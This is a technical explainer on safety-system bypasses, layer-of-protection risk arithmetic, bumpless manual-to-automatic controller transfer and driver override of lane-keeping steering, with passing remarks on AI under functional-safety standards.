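The separation a layer needs depends on how much the plant relies on it. For functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for independence from the control system "wherever reasonably practicable", along with testing and management of changes. The Coast Guard requires independent control and safety systems but generally lets them share sensors, except those used to control propulsion speed, propeller pitch and direction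 of rotation.

Separation also lets the trip work even when the controller cannot be inspected, as with the starter whose program is separate from the PLC's.

### Multiplying the layers

An overfilled petrol tank led to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts that the investigation board recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling and a commonly agreed method for deciding how reliable they should be. One such method, layer of protection analysis, multiplies the frequency of a fault by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed.

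HSE's guidance supplies most of the numbers for the reactor. A company may not claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system. Over the 8,760 hours in a year this comes to 0.088, or roughly 0.1 failures a year. The usual figure for an operator failing to respond correctly to an alarm is 0.1, although exceptional care with alarms and training may bring it down to 0.01. A process interlock of low integrity also gets 0.1. Suppose that the safety instrumented system fails with probability 0.01. Then

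0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

or one accident in 100,000 years, before counting the relief valve.

Nobody can observe a reactor for 100,000 years to check the result, so its accuracy depends on the inputs. Even the 0.01 is an average that depends on maintenance. A jammed trip valve goes unnoticed until someone tests it or it is needed. If such hidden failures arise at a rate of λ per year and engineers test every T years, a failure goes undetected for T/2 years on average, and the average probability that the valve fails when needed is about λT/2. With λ = 0.02 and a test every year, this gives 0.01. Testing only every two years doubles the probability to 0.02.

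A bypass has a similar effect. Suppose the safety system is in bypass for 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year, during which it is certain to fail:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199.

The average probability of failure has roughly doubled, to 0.02, which roughly doubles the accident rate. The added risk is concentrated in those 88 hours, when the accident rate is 100 times its usual level because the last multiplier is 1 instead of 0.01.

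This calculation assumes that faults are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. But plants often bypass trips during start-up, when conditions are changing and people are busy. Operators did so before the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience's plant in West Virginia. If a tenth of all faults occurred during the bypassed 1% of the year, the safety system would fail on 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 of them. The accident rate would be about eleven times the original figure, with the same hours of bypass.

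The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a fault arises and there is a 1 in 200 chance that a shared cause, such as a failed power supply, has disabled the alarm, the interlock and the safety system. Although this is less likely than the failure of any single layer, it raises the probability that all three fail from 0.0001 to about 0.0051, and the accident rate increases about fiftyfold. Adding another layer on the same power supply would barely change the result.

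The vapour recovery unit's arrangement was even worse, because the fault that created the danger also disabled the protection. If a failure of the reactor's controller disabled all three layers, each would fail with probability 1, and the expected rate would be 0.1 accidents a year. An analyst who did not trace the wiring could still estimate the rate at 0.00001 a year.

### Governing a bypass

Plants can't avoid bypasses altogether. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky*, a white paper for the supplier Schneider Electric, lists reasons for using them that include start-up, maintenance, testing and replacing faulty instruments. For example, if a technician unplugs the safety system's thermometer without a bypass, the reactor may trip. Under IEC 61511, designers should minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present, and the standard sets conditions for those that remain.

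A bypass must first be authorised. The process may continue with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Locks, passwords or similar means must prevent unauthorised use of the bypass switches. In another podcast episode, Kenexis recommends treating each bypass as a temporary change to the plant, with a written request, a risk assessment and approvals from instrumentation, operations and possibly management. The consultancy sells software for this procedure, but the podcast's host, Ed Marszal, has contributed to the US committee on these standards since 1994. Under such a procedure, the organisation can overrule the safety system only after several people have reviewed the reasons, so an operator in a hurry cannot do it alone.

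The standard also requires a maximum bypass duration. Marszal ties it to the repair time engineers already assume in their failure calculations, commonly 72 hours. He traces this number to a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon and isn't repaired until the day shift arrives on Monday. One 72-hour bypass a year raises the example system's probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to about 0.018, so a single weekend accounts for most of the 1% considered above.

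If a bypass's time limit expires before the repair is complete, Marszal's software sends a reminder by email, which leaves the reactor unprotected until someone responds. An automatic expiry would instead restore the trip while its thermometer is still being repaired, and would probably shut down the plant. The standard leaves the choice open, with a note that designers can consider enforcing time limits and restricting how many bypasses are active at once.

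Substitute measures are often people. Marszal would first look for another device that does the same job. Failing that, he would assign a person and write down which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do, after checking that a human being has enough time to do it. If this person fails one time in ten, the average for 1% of the year in bypass becomes

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

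which removes most of the harm. But the calculation already includes an operator who responds to the 90°C alarm. If the substitute is the same operator watching the same screen, the plant has counted one person twice and gained little or nothing.

Control room staff must also be able to see when a bypass is active, particularly after a shift change. IEC 61511 lists this among the information that the operator's display may need to include. Elliott notes that if the display belongs to the ordinary control system and that system fails, operators can see neither the process nor the bypasses. HSE asks for overrides to be recorded, monitored and reviewed. Reviewers might find, for instance, that operators bypass one trip every week, which suggests a faulty sensor or a badly chosen threshold. Elliott, whose employer sells a software alternative to traditional key switches, says the switches leave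 no such record.

Ending a bypass hands authority back to the safety system, and this handoff can also go wrong. If the measured temperature is above the trip point when someone removes the bypass, the plant trips immediately. Elliott says his company's software can block the removal of a bypass in this situation, and he presents this as an advantage. Blocking the removal avoids a needless shutdown if a sensor is still faulty, but if the reactor really is too hot, it prevents a trip that is needed. Only the substitute measures then protect the plant, so someone has to check the temperature by other means to find out which case it is.

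Software bypasses can also weaken the separation between the safety system and the control system, because a command to disable the safety system may travel through the control system. IEC 61511 requires that incorrect data from the control system not compromise safety. It also restricts forcing, in which an engineer uses the programming tool to hold a value, such as a level reading of 50%, regardless of the inputs. Marszal reads the standard as allowing forcing for maintenance, under written procedures and access controls, but never for running the process. A check on an AI agent's tool calls has the same weakness if the agent can edit the check's settings.

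### AI and functional-safety standards

HSE's control-system guidance was written when parts of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, were still drafts. The guidance already advises companies to treat a "deductive or learning system" in direct control of a process as novel and to assess the risks accordingly.

The main international document on the subject is now ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report. It covers three uses: AI performing a safety function itself, a conventional safety function guarding equipment that AI controls, and engineers using AI to help design safety functions. The report describes properties, risks and available methods, but it does not set requirements that a product could pass or fail.

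A successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for the same three uses and will work alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series will apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning. Part 3, a collection of examples listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. There is no sign that any part has been published since. For cars, ISO has already published PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024). ISO says its scope includes safety requirements, data quality and design measures that contain AI failures.

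The second of the three uses keeps the reactor's arrangement but puts a different controller at the bottom. The trip doesn't depend on how the controller works, but the risk calculation still depends on how often the controller fails. Suppose a learned controller drives the reactor towards danger ten times a year instead of 0.1. With the same three layers, the accident rate rises 100-fold, to 0.001 a year. Even that figure is optimistic, because HSE applies a probability of failure on demand only to systems that have to act no more than once a year. A safety system that acts more often must meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour, because it has become part of the plant's routine operation.

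HSE also expects companies to support a controller's claimed failure rate with experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. Such evidence is hard to obtain for a controller that keeps learning, because its past record comes from a version that has since changed.

Using AI for the safety function itself is harder to justify. HSE notes that IEC 61508 sets stricter requirements for components without well-defined behaviour. The Coast Guard requires a marine inspection officer to approve any change to the logic of programmable control and alarm systems after verification testing. A neural network that kept learning at sea would presumably break this rule. One whose weights were fixed before testing could comply, even though no inspector could read its logic.

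## Control theory: switching between manual and automatic without a jump

A contact on a selector switch can signal to a controller that an operator has taken over. The controller still needs a rule for what to do until the operator gives control back. Control theory supplies one for the proportional-integral (PI) controller, which computes its command as

u = Ke + I, with dI/dt = (K/Tᵢ)e.

Here e is the error, K is the gain and I is the integral term. If the error stays constant, the integral term takes Tᵢ minutes, the integral time, to add as much to the command as the proportional term Ke adds immediately.

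A result about this equation applies to a large share of industrial controllers. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong province, where 94.4% of the controllers were PI and 3.7% were PID, which adds a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing.

### Ten minutes in manual

Suppose the tank pump has a PI controller with a setpoint of 200 centimetres, a gain of 2 percentage points per centimetre and an integral time of 2 minutes. Heavy use has lowered the level to 195 centimetres, so the error is 5 and the proportional term is 10. The integral term is 30, so the command is 40%. An operator learns that a joint in the tank wall leaks above 197 centimetres, switches to manual and sets the pump to 60%. The flow at that setting happens to match what customers draw, so the level stays at 195 until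 the operator switches back ten minutes later.

If the program froze I at 30 during those ten minutes, the command on return is 10 + 30 = 40%, and the pump drops by 20 points. If the program left the integral running, I rose by (2/2) × 5 = 5 points a minute to 80, and the command on return is 90%, a jump of 30 points upward. A running integral would have given exactly 60% if the operator had switched back after four minutes, but only by coincidence.

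To return at 60%, the program has to solve 60 = Ke + I for the integral, which gives I = 60 − 10 = 50. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* documents this calculation in a commercial controller. When an operator sets the output on a screen, the program computes the integral that would produce the same output. When a separate hand/auto station bypasses the controller, the program uses a "tieback", a signal from the station carrying the commanded value. A tieback is more useful than the auxiliary contact on a hand-off-auto switch, which indicates only the switch's position. The tieback also has to be accurate. If it reads 55% while the pump runs at 60%, the program sets I to 45 and the pump drops by 5 points on return.

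Switching from automatic to manual can cause a jump too. If the controller is running the pump at 40% and the manual knob was left at 30%, the pump will drop to 30% as soon as the operator selects manual. Software can avoid this by copying the controller's last command into the manual setting. Åström and Murray describe another common solution, which gives the operator buttons like those on a car's cruise control. The buttons raise or lower the command from its present value, so there is no old setting to cause a jump.

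### The tracking law

Tracking, also called back-calculation, corrects the integral continuously while the controller is out of use. It adds one term to the integral's equation:

dI/dt = (K/Tᵢ)e + (u_actual − u_computed)/Tₜ.

The command that reaches the actuator is u_actual, and u_computed is the controller's own result, Ke + I. The tracking time Tₜ sets how fast the difference between them shrinks. In normal automatic operation the two are equal, so the extra term is zero.

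When the operator takes over in the example, u_actual is 60 and u_computed is 40. With a tracking time of 0.2 minutes, the extra term starts at 20/0.2 = 100 points a minute, and most of the gap closes within the first minute. A small gap remains because the error of 5 continues to push the integral up by 5 points a minute. The two effects balance when

u_computed − u_actual = Tₜ(K/Tᵢ)e = 0.2 × 5 = 1.

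The controller therefore returns at 61%, a jump of one percentage point. Åström and Murray note that tracking is exact only when the ordinary input to the integral is zero. They recommend making the tracking gain, which corresponds to 1/Tₜ, larger than the integral gain.

A longer tracking time leaves a larger gap. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026), a review with new simulations, reports that several authors advise setting Tₜ equal to Tᵢ in a PI controller. In the example, this would leave a gap of 2 × 5 = 10 points, so the pump would jump from 60% to 70% when the controller returns to automatic. The advice comes from work on actuators at their limits, where a gap of that size is harmless, as the next example shows.

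A very short tracking time instead makes the switch sensitive to sensor noise. Suppose the program recalculates I exactly at every reading, and a ripple makes the sensor read 192 just before the switch. The error is then 8, and the program sets I to 60 − 16 = 44. At the next reading the level is 195 again and the command is 10 + 44 = 54%, six points too low. A longer tracking time averages over the ripples but can leave a gap, so the designer has to accept either some sensitivity to noise or some leftover gap.

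MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* simulates the switch on a process that responds slowly and after a delay. A manual signal first brings the process to its target of 40, and a PID controller takes over at 150 seconds. The output shows no bump when tracking is on, but when it is off, the transient is so large that the plot's vertical axis runs to 600 instead of 50. The size of the transient can't be generalized, because this is one process chosen by a software maker, but the cause is the same as in the tank example, where the integral term was not kept in line with the manual signal.

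### Windup at the actuator's limits

An actuator at its limit doesn't respond to the controller, just as in manual. Suppose customers draw so much water that the pump reaches 100% while the level is still 195, with the proportional term at 10 and the integral at 90. For ten minutes the pump runs at full speed and the level stays at 195, while the integral climbs by 5 points a minute to 140. The computed command is now 150%, but the pump is still running at its maximum of 100%.

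An operator then lowers the setpoint to 190, which changes the error from 5 to −5. The controller should slow the pump at once, but it computes −10 + 140 = 130%. Because of this problem, which engineers call windup, the integral has to fall for six minutes, at 5 points a minute, before the pump starts to slow.

The tracking term fixes this without modification, because u_actual is 100 while the pump is at its limit. With Tₜ equal to Tᵢ, the integral settles at about 100 and the computed command at 110%. When the setpoint changes, the command becomes −10 + 100 = 90%, and the pump slows immediately. In general, this tracking time makes the command leave the limit as soon as the error changes sign. The 10-point gap would cause a bump after manual operation, but it is harmless here because the pump cannot follow a command above 100%.

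Åström and Murray simulate the effect with a car on cruise control that meets a six-degree hill at 5 seconds. The throttle opens fully and the integral builds up. The speed returns to its target at 25 seconds, but the computed command is still above the limit, so the speed overshoots and doesn't settle until 40 seconds. The overshoot disappears when the controller uses tracking.

Rockwell Automation uses a simpler method at the limits, where it freezes the integral. This works because the computed and actual commands are equal when the integral stops. Freezing caused a 20-point drop after manual operation because the operator had moved the actual command away from the computed one. Caparroz and colleagues also describe an instantaneous version of tracking, which removes the whole gap at once. It gets the actuator off its limit quickly and needs no tuning, but it usually makes the controller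 follow setpoint changes less well.

In the lecture slides *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, Sala (2023) traces both problems to an integrator that keeps adding up errors it can no longer influence. The slides also list the case where one controller takes over from another. Process engineers often connect two controllers to one actuator through a selector, an arrangement they call override control. For example, a second controller might limit the pump's outlet pressure, with the selector passing on the lower of the two commands. While the pressure controller holds the pump at 60%, the level controller needs tracking just as it would if a person had set that value. With Tₜ equal to Tᵢ, the level controller's integral settles at 60 and its command at 60 + 2e. That command stays above 60% as long as the level is too low, so the selector keeps passing on the pressure controller's command.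 Once the level rises above the setpoint, the level controller has the lower command and takes over.

### Keeping the command or keeping the result

With the integral reset to 50, the pump returns to automatic at exactly 60%. But the level is still 5 centimetres below the setpoint, so the integral starts rising by 5 points a minute. If the level hasn't moved after one minute, the command is 65%. The pump then delivers more than customers draw, the level climbs past 197 centimetres, and the joint leaks.

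The controller cannot settle any earlier. Åström and Murray give a short proof that if the command and the error of a controller with integral action both reach constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise the integral would keep changing the command. If demand stays the same after the smooth transfer, the pump eventually returns to 60%, where the operator had left it, but the controller has brought the level to 200 and so undone the operator's adjustment.

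Setpoint tracking prevents this. During manual operation, the program copies the current measurement into the setpoint, so when the controller returns to automatic, the setpoint is 195 and the error is zero. The integral is then 60, and the command stays at 60%.

| Treatment during manual | Setpoint on return | Integral | Command on return | Command a minute later, if the level is still 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
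| Integral frozen | 200 | 30 | 40% | 45% |
| Integral left running | 200 | 80 | 90% | 95% |
| Integral reset to match the command | 200 | 50 | 60% | 65% |
| Integral reset and setpoint tracking | 195 | 60 | 60% | 60% |

Setpoint tracking is the wrong choice if the level the operator left was only temporary. Suppose the operator had let the level fall to 150 centimetres while flushing a pipe. The controller would then hold the tank at 150 until someone entered 200 again, and the fire hydrants would have less water in reserve. The measurements alone don't show whether the operator chose the level or it was a side effect of the work.

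Setpoint tracking also copies whatever the sensor reads when the controller returns to automatic. If the level is falling and happens to be at 195 at that moment, 195 becomes the setpoint, although no one chose it.

Engineers disagree over which of these arrangements the word "bumpless" describes. *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* (McMillan, 2015) answers a question from Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer at a pharmaceutical company. In Hrankowsky's plants, 99% of uses of the word imply that the setpoint matches the measurement when the controller returns to automatic, so the controller takes no action until one of them changes. The other 1% imply only that the command starts from its present value. These percentages are his impression, not survey results.

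McMillan sides with the narrower meaning. He considers a transfer without a jump a basic requirement for every loop, whatever the setpoint, and setpoint tracking a separate option that depends on the process and its operators. He cites the International Society of Automation's dictionary, which gives the starting bias as the manual output minus the gain times the error, the same formula that gave 50 for the tank. *Transfer from Manual to Automatic*, a page from an ABB manual, also calls a transfer without setpoint tracking "still bumpless", although the process then ramps towards the old setpoint. The narrower meaning is more useful because it separates the decision to avoid a jump from the decision to track the setpoint. If a specification asks only for "bumpless transfer", the operator of the leaking tank could get a controller with or without setpoint tracking.

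McMillan uses setpoint tracking to reach a new operating point sooner, not to preserve the operator's result. In some chemical processes, he enables it so that the loop returns to automatic with no error, and then has the start-up sequence change the setpoint to the desired value. On the tank, a change from 195 to 200 would immediately raise the command by 10 points through the proportional term. Without setpoint tracking, the integral term alone would take two minutes to add as much. He therefore deliberately introduces a jump after a bumpless transfer. He warns that a sudden change can disturb other users of the same supply and worry operators even when it does no harm.

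If a controller has no integral term, Rockwell Automation's program adjusts the bias, the fixed part of the command, to match the operator's output. For the tank it would set the bias to 50, and the command would stay at 60% for as long as the level stayed at 195. The setpoint is still 200, but nothing drives the level towards it. The ABB manual calls this maintaining the offset that existed at the transfer. The leaking joint stays dry, but an operator who later looks at the screen will see a controller in automatic and a level that never reaches the setpoint.

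### Chains of controllers

In many plants, the level controller would set the goal for a flow controller instead of driving the pump directly. The flow controller measures the water entering the tank and adjusts the pump. Engineers call this a cascade. The flow controller can correct a change in supply pressure before it affects the level.

Suppose the operator puts the flow controller in manual and sets the pump so that the flow is 60% of its maximum. The level controller remains in automatic, but its output, the requested flow, no longer has any effect. If the error stays at 5 centimetres for ten minutes, with the same settings as before, the level controller's integral winds up until the requested flow reaches 90%, even though the operator never touched that controller.

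The lower controller therefore has to send information back to the upper one. Plants often build cascades from standard software modules called function blocks, each with a mode such as manual, automatic or cascade. In cascade mode, a block takes its setpoint from the block above and returns a back-calculation signal containing a value and a status. When the lower block leaves cascade mode, the status shows that it is no longer using the upper block's output. The upper block then suspends normal control and sets its output to the returned value. The ABB manual describes a similar link that lets an upper PID controller's output track a value supplied by the auto/manual block below it.

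The returned value must be in the same units as the upper controller's output. If the pump needs 70% of full speed to deliver 60% of maximum flow, the level controller must receive 60%. If it received 70%, it would request 10 percentage points too much flow when it resumed control.

A complete alignment starts at the bottom of the chain and works up. The flow controller's integral is set to match the pump speed, its setpoint to match the measured flow, and the level controller's integral to match that setpoint. The level controller's setpoint still has to be either 195 or 200, so the choice between keeping the operator's result and keeping the old goal moves to the top of the chain.

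In *RE: PID Bumpless changeover*, a post on an automation forum, Caro describes two ways to return a lower controller to cascade, both of which engineers call bumpless. In the first, the lower controller's setpoint tracks the measurement during manual operation. In the second, the upper controller's setpoint stays in force while the lower controller discards its accumulated integral and the initial proportional and derivative terms, then moves gradually under integral action. Caro prefers the second method when the process should settle at a value calculated higher up, and he says all commercial PID controllers offer both.

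The gradual method depends on a correct setpoint from the upper-level controller. If the level controller has wound up to a setpoint of 90% flow, the flow controller will move smoothly from 60% towards 90%, so an operator who watches for a bump will miss the fault.

The same upward signal helps when the lower controller is in automatic but responds slowly. McMillan suggests limiting how fast the lower setpoint can change, which protects other users of the supply, and enabling what he calls external reset feedback in the upper controller. This feedback sends the value the lower loop has actually reached to the upper controller's integral term, so the integral doesn't run ahead of that value.

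### An operator within a predictive scheme

In a cascade, the upper controller waits while a person operates the lower loop. This may be unacceptable where parts of a plant strongly affect one another and the rest must keep running automatically. Alamir, Bonnay and colleagues (2017) consider this problem in *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator*, for a plant in Grenoble that cools superconducting equipment with helium.

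The controlled part of the plant has two subsystems, which exchange heat and helium. Each has its own predictive controller, which uses a model to plan its commands for roughly the next eight minutes, applies the first, and plans again five seconds later. A coordinator sets the goals for both controllers without access to their internal models. It sends each controller a forecast of how the other subsystem will affect its own, and each returns a forecast of how its subsystem will affect the other. They repeat this exchange until the forecasts agree. In the simulations, 400 rounds took about 0.31 seconds. When each controller instead ignored the other subsystem, the simulated refrigerator became unstable.

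An operator can intervene at two levels. At one level, the operator fixes a setpoint, such as the level of liquid helium. The coordinator then treats that value as a constraint and chooses the best values for the other setpoints, which requires no other change to the design.

The other is to take over an actuator, such as the valve that feeds the helium bath. The subsystem's controller loses control of that valve, and the design treats the operator as a new, third subsystem. The valve's position becomes an outside influence that the controller must plan around, like the pressure and temperature of the helium arriving from the other subsystem. The remaining automatic control keeps running and takes the operator's action into account, whereas in tracking a single controller only stays ready to resume.

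Removing a valve from a controller changes the system, and Alamir and colleagues warn that some takeovers may threaten stability or require new tuning. An engineer would have to recalculate whether the exchange of forecasts converges, which is possible because the controllers and models are linear and known. The design also needs a forecast of the operator's valve position over the next eight minutes, which a person doesn't normally supply. The simplest choice would be to assume that the valve will stay where it is, but that forecast would be wrong every time the operator moved it. Alamir and colleagues promise a smooth operator handover in their abstract and work out how it would be done, but they simulate only automatic operation.

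### Controllers with more than one number to set

A PI controller stores only one number that matters at the switch, the integral, but other controllers store more. Caparroz and colleagues point out that a derivative filter or a feedforward path, which acts on a measured disturbance before it causes an error, can also become inconsistent with the command that reached the actuator. In that case, correcting only the integral leaves a transient.

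Many advanced controllers contain an observer, a model that runs alongside the process and estimates quantities that no sensor measures. Åström and Murray's remedy for windup in these controllers is to feed the observer the actual command instead of the computed one, so that its estimates follow the real process. If the observer receives a value of 150% when the pump is at 100%, its estimates go wrong. The remedy also works in manual operation, because the observer can use the actual command whether it comes from the controller or the operator.

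A controller that hasn't been following the process needs a starting state when it takes over. One method is to find a state that would explain the most recent command and measurement. Grapentin, Hans and Raisch (2025), in *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines*, use it to switch between a controller that extracts the most power from the wind and another that holds a requested power. At the switch, the program calculates what the incoming controller would have commanded one step earlier for different possible internal states and measurements. It chooses the state that brings the calculated command and assumed measurement closest to the real ones, measured by the sum of the squared differences. For a PI controller, this method gives the same answer as earlier, because if the error was 5 and the command was 60, only an integral of 50 fits both.

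Grapentin and colleagues tested the method on a detailed simulation of a 3.4-megawatt turbine. As the wind dropped, the controllers alternated several times in ten seconds, without large jumps in the blade angle or generator torque. The researchers did not simulate the same wind without the method, so the test doesn't show how much the method contributed to the smoothness. They found a wide range of conditions in which either controller is stable, but they analysed each controller separately. Rapid switching can destabilise a system even when every controller is stable by itself and the command is smooth at each switch.

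Another approach is to store less in the controller. An incremental controller computes only the change in the command and adds it to the last value sent:

Δu = K(e_now − e_before) + (K/Tᵢ)e_now Δt.

For the tank, with a reading every second and a steady error of 5, the change is 5/60, or about 0.08 points, so the first automatic command after a manual command of 60% is 60.08%. There is no separate integral to align, because the last command is stored in shared memory that an operator or another controller can also write to. The stored previous error still has to be recent. If it is 0 from before the manual period and the error is now 5, the proportional part adds 10 points at once.

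Herbst (2019), in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, simulates such a switch on a power converter with a 250-volt output. A PI controller and an observer-based controller alternated, both updating the same stored command, and the command did not jump at the switch, either in a steady state or in the middle of a change. Herbst starts the observer with the latest measurement, a rate of change of zero, and a disturbance that exactly cancels the present command. These values are correct only if the process is at rest, so he advises running the observer for a while before switching during a change.

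### What someone must know about the state

These methods work only if someone knows which stored numbers affect the controller's next command and a program can change them. If a controller displayed its integral but didn't accept a new value, an operator would be able to predict the bump but not prevent it.

The state also has to be small enough to set from the information available. One known command gives one equation, which is enough for one unknown. Suppose the controller also stores a filter value F that fades within a minute, so that u = Ke + I + F. If Ke = 10, then I = 50, F = 0 and I = 40, F = 10 both give a command of 60%. A minute later, the second pair gives a command 10 points lower than the first. A program would need more past readings to choose between the pairs, and the number of readings needed grows with the size of the state.

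Finally, the state and the inputs together must determine the next command. If a controller added a random amount of up to 3 points in either direction each time, setting the integral to 50 would guarantee only a command between 57% and 63%. An AI agent that resumes work from a written summary falls further short of this condition.

Bumpless transfer can work even if the controller's rule changes, as long as someone can read the change. If a self-tuning controller raises its gain from 2 to 3 during the manual period, an integral of 50 would give an output of 15 + 50 = 65% on return to automatic. A program that can read the new gain sets the integral to 45 instead, which keeps the output at 60%. Herbst gives similar corrections for changes to a running controller and shows in simulation that they prevent jumps when the process is at its setpoint.

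Engineers can also limit how fast the actuator's command changes, which requires no access to the controller. With a limit of 5 percentage points a minute, a controller that resumed control with an output of 90% would take at least six minutes to bring the pump up from 60%. This protects the equipment from a sudden change and gives the operator time to intervene, but it doesn't remove the excess in the integral, so the pump still speeds up unless someone steps in.

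## Driver experiments and vehicle rules: overriding lane-keeping by steering torque

The operator and the controller take turns controlling the tank pump, but in a car with lane-keeping assist, the driver and the assist motor turn the steering column at the same time. The driver overrides the motor by turning harder than it does, and the system has to infer from the torque in the column whether the driver meant to take over.

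### Two torques on one column

Torque is turning force, the push at the rim of the wheel multiplied by the distance from the centre. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, describe the motion of the column with an equation of this form:

Iθ̈ + bθ̇ = τ_driver + τ_assist + τ_road.

Here θ is the steering wheel angle, I is the inertia of the steering mechanism and b is its damping. The torques on the right-hand side come from the driver's hands, the assist motor and the tyres, which tend to straighten as the car moves.

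When the wheel is still, the left side of the equation is zero and the three torques balance. Suppose the motor pulls left with 2 newton-metres (Nm) to bring the car back to the centre of the lane, and the tyres pull left with 1 Nm. If we ignore ordinary power steering, a driver who pulls right with 3 Nm holds the wheel where it is, and one who pulls right with 4 Nm turns it to the right. No program has to detect the driver, because the torques add up and the driver overrides the motor by producing more torque than the motor and tyres combined.

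Designers therefore cap the assist torque. If a bad camera image made the controller command 20 Nm, a cap of 3 Nm would still let the driver steer. The cap has to hold even when the lane-keeping program is wrong, so it is safer to put the cap in the motor's electronics than in that program, for the same reason that a reactor's trip has its own thermometer.

The car also needs to measure the torque the driver applies. In a common design, a thin steel rod called a torsion bar joins the upper part of the steering column, which carries the wheel, to the lower part, which the motor drives. Torque twists the bar, and a sensor measures the angle between its ends. If the bar twists by one degree for every 2 Nm, a twist of 1.5 degrees indicates 3 Nm. Nishimura and colleagues put a force sensor between the wheel and the shaft of their simulator for the same purpose.

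This reading does not directly measure the driver's intention. If the driver lets go, the wheel follows the motor and the bar hardly twists. If the driver merely holds the wheel still, the bar twists under the full torque of the motor and tyres, just as it would if the driver were deliberately resisting. Similarly, when the car moved the way the motor was pulling, Nishimura and colleagues could not distinguish a driver who accepted the guidance from one who was resisting it and losing, because that would require measuring the torque of the arm muscles.

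### Telling a decision from a bump

A lane-keeping system that yielded to the slightest steering torque would stop working at every pothole. Designers therefore need a torque threshold, a time filter and hysteresis, meaning a lower threshold for ending the override than for starting it. Carmakers don't publish their settings, so the figures here are illustrative. Park, Han and Lee (2018) presume in *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* that these settings are trade secrets.

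Take a threshold of 2 Nm and a filter that averages recent readings with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. If a steady torque T begins at time zero, the filtered value after t seconds is

T_filtered = T(1 − e^(−t/0.2)).

A pothole that jerks the wheel with 4 Nm for 0.05 seconds raises the filtered value to only 0.88 Nm, which is too low to trigger an override. A driver who applies 4 Nm crosses the threshold after 0.14 seconds, and one who applies 2.5 Nm crosses it after 0.32 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 9 metres. A driver who applies 1.9 Nm never crosses it.

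The filter doesn't remove the torque from a resting hand, because that torque lasts longer than a twentieth of a second. A hand pressing down with 5 newtons on the side of the rim, at a radius of 0.19 metres, produces 0.95 Nm, which is safely below the threshold. If the driver leans on the wheel with 12 newtons, the torque is 2.28 Nm and the system registers an override.

Hysteresis deals with torque that hovers around the threshold. Without it, a driver whose pull wavers between 1.9 and 2.1 Nm could switch the assistance on and off repeatedly. A better rule is

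yielding = filtered torque above 2 Nm OR (yielding a moment ago AND filtered torque has not stayed below 1 Nm for 2 seconds).

This resembles the latch on the reactor's trip, except that it resets itself. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist with both steering and speed, requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between standby and active modes.

The two-second wait matters most in a lane change. A driver moving to the right turns the wheel right and then left again to straighten up, so the torque passes through zero while the car is between lanes. If the override ended at that moment, the system would start to pull the car back into the lane it was leaving.

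Torque well below the override threshold still suggests that someone is holding the wheel. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), the main international rules on steering equipment, requires a warning if the system corrects the car's lane position twice within three minutes and the driver does not steer during the corrections. The warning must sound during the second correction. Light torque should therefore count as a sign that the driver is present, but not as an override.

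### Blending, suspending and switching off

Once the system has recognised an override, it can respond in three ways.

| Response | Assist torque while the driver steers | How assistance returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | falls as the driver resists | gradually, as the conflict ends | the driver feels opposition at first |
| Suspend and resume | zero | automatically, once the driver seems to have finished | it may return too soon |
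| Switch off | zero | only when the driver switches it on | the driver may not notice that it has gone |

The best response to an override depends partly on why the driver steered. A driver who swerved around a pothole probably wants lane-keeping to resume, but one who took over because the system followed the wrong lane markings through roadworks probably doesn't, and resuming automatically would repeat the error.

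A 2018 United Nations amendment covers systems that change lanes at the driver's command. The driver's steering must override the system, which may then stay on standby rather than switch off, "provided that priority is given to the driver during the overriding period". The driver must also be able to switch the system off at any time with a single action, and it then stays off until a deliberate action reactivates it.

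When assistance resumes, it also needs a target lane. If the driver has changed lanes, the controller can aim for the old lane or the new one, much as the tank controller could return to its old setpoint or adopt the level the operator had left. Restoring torque gradually would not correct a wrong choice of lane.

### The 50-newton limit

Under Regulation 79, a driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force. The limit covers corrective steering, which briefly counters a drift out of the lane or a gust of wind, and emergency steering, which tries to avoid a collision. It also covers continuous lane keeping and lane changes at the driver's command. The standby clause appears only in the lane-change rules.

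In the lane-change test, the driver signals a lane change on a straight track, then holds the wheel firmly to keep the car going straight while the system tries to steer into the next lane. Testers repeat the manoeuvre in the other direction. The car passes if the driver never needs more than 50 newtons of force.

The limit is a force at the rim, so the torque depends on the size of the wheel. With a radius of 0.19 metres,

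50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 Nm.

On a bus steering wheel with a radius of 0.25 metres, a force of 50 N produces a torque of 12.5 Nm. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a 2020 proposal to let testers measure the override as torque, using either the car's internal sensor or a steering robot.

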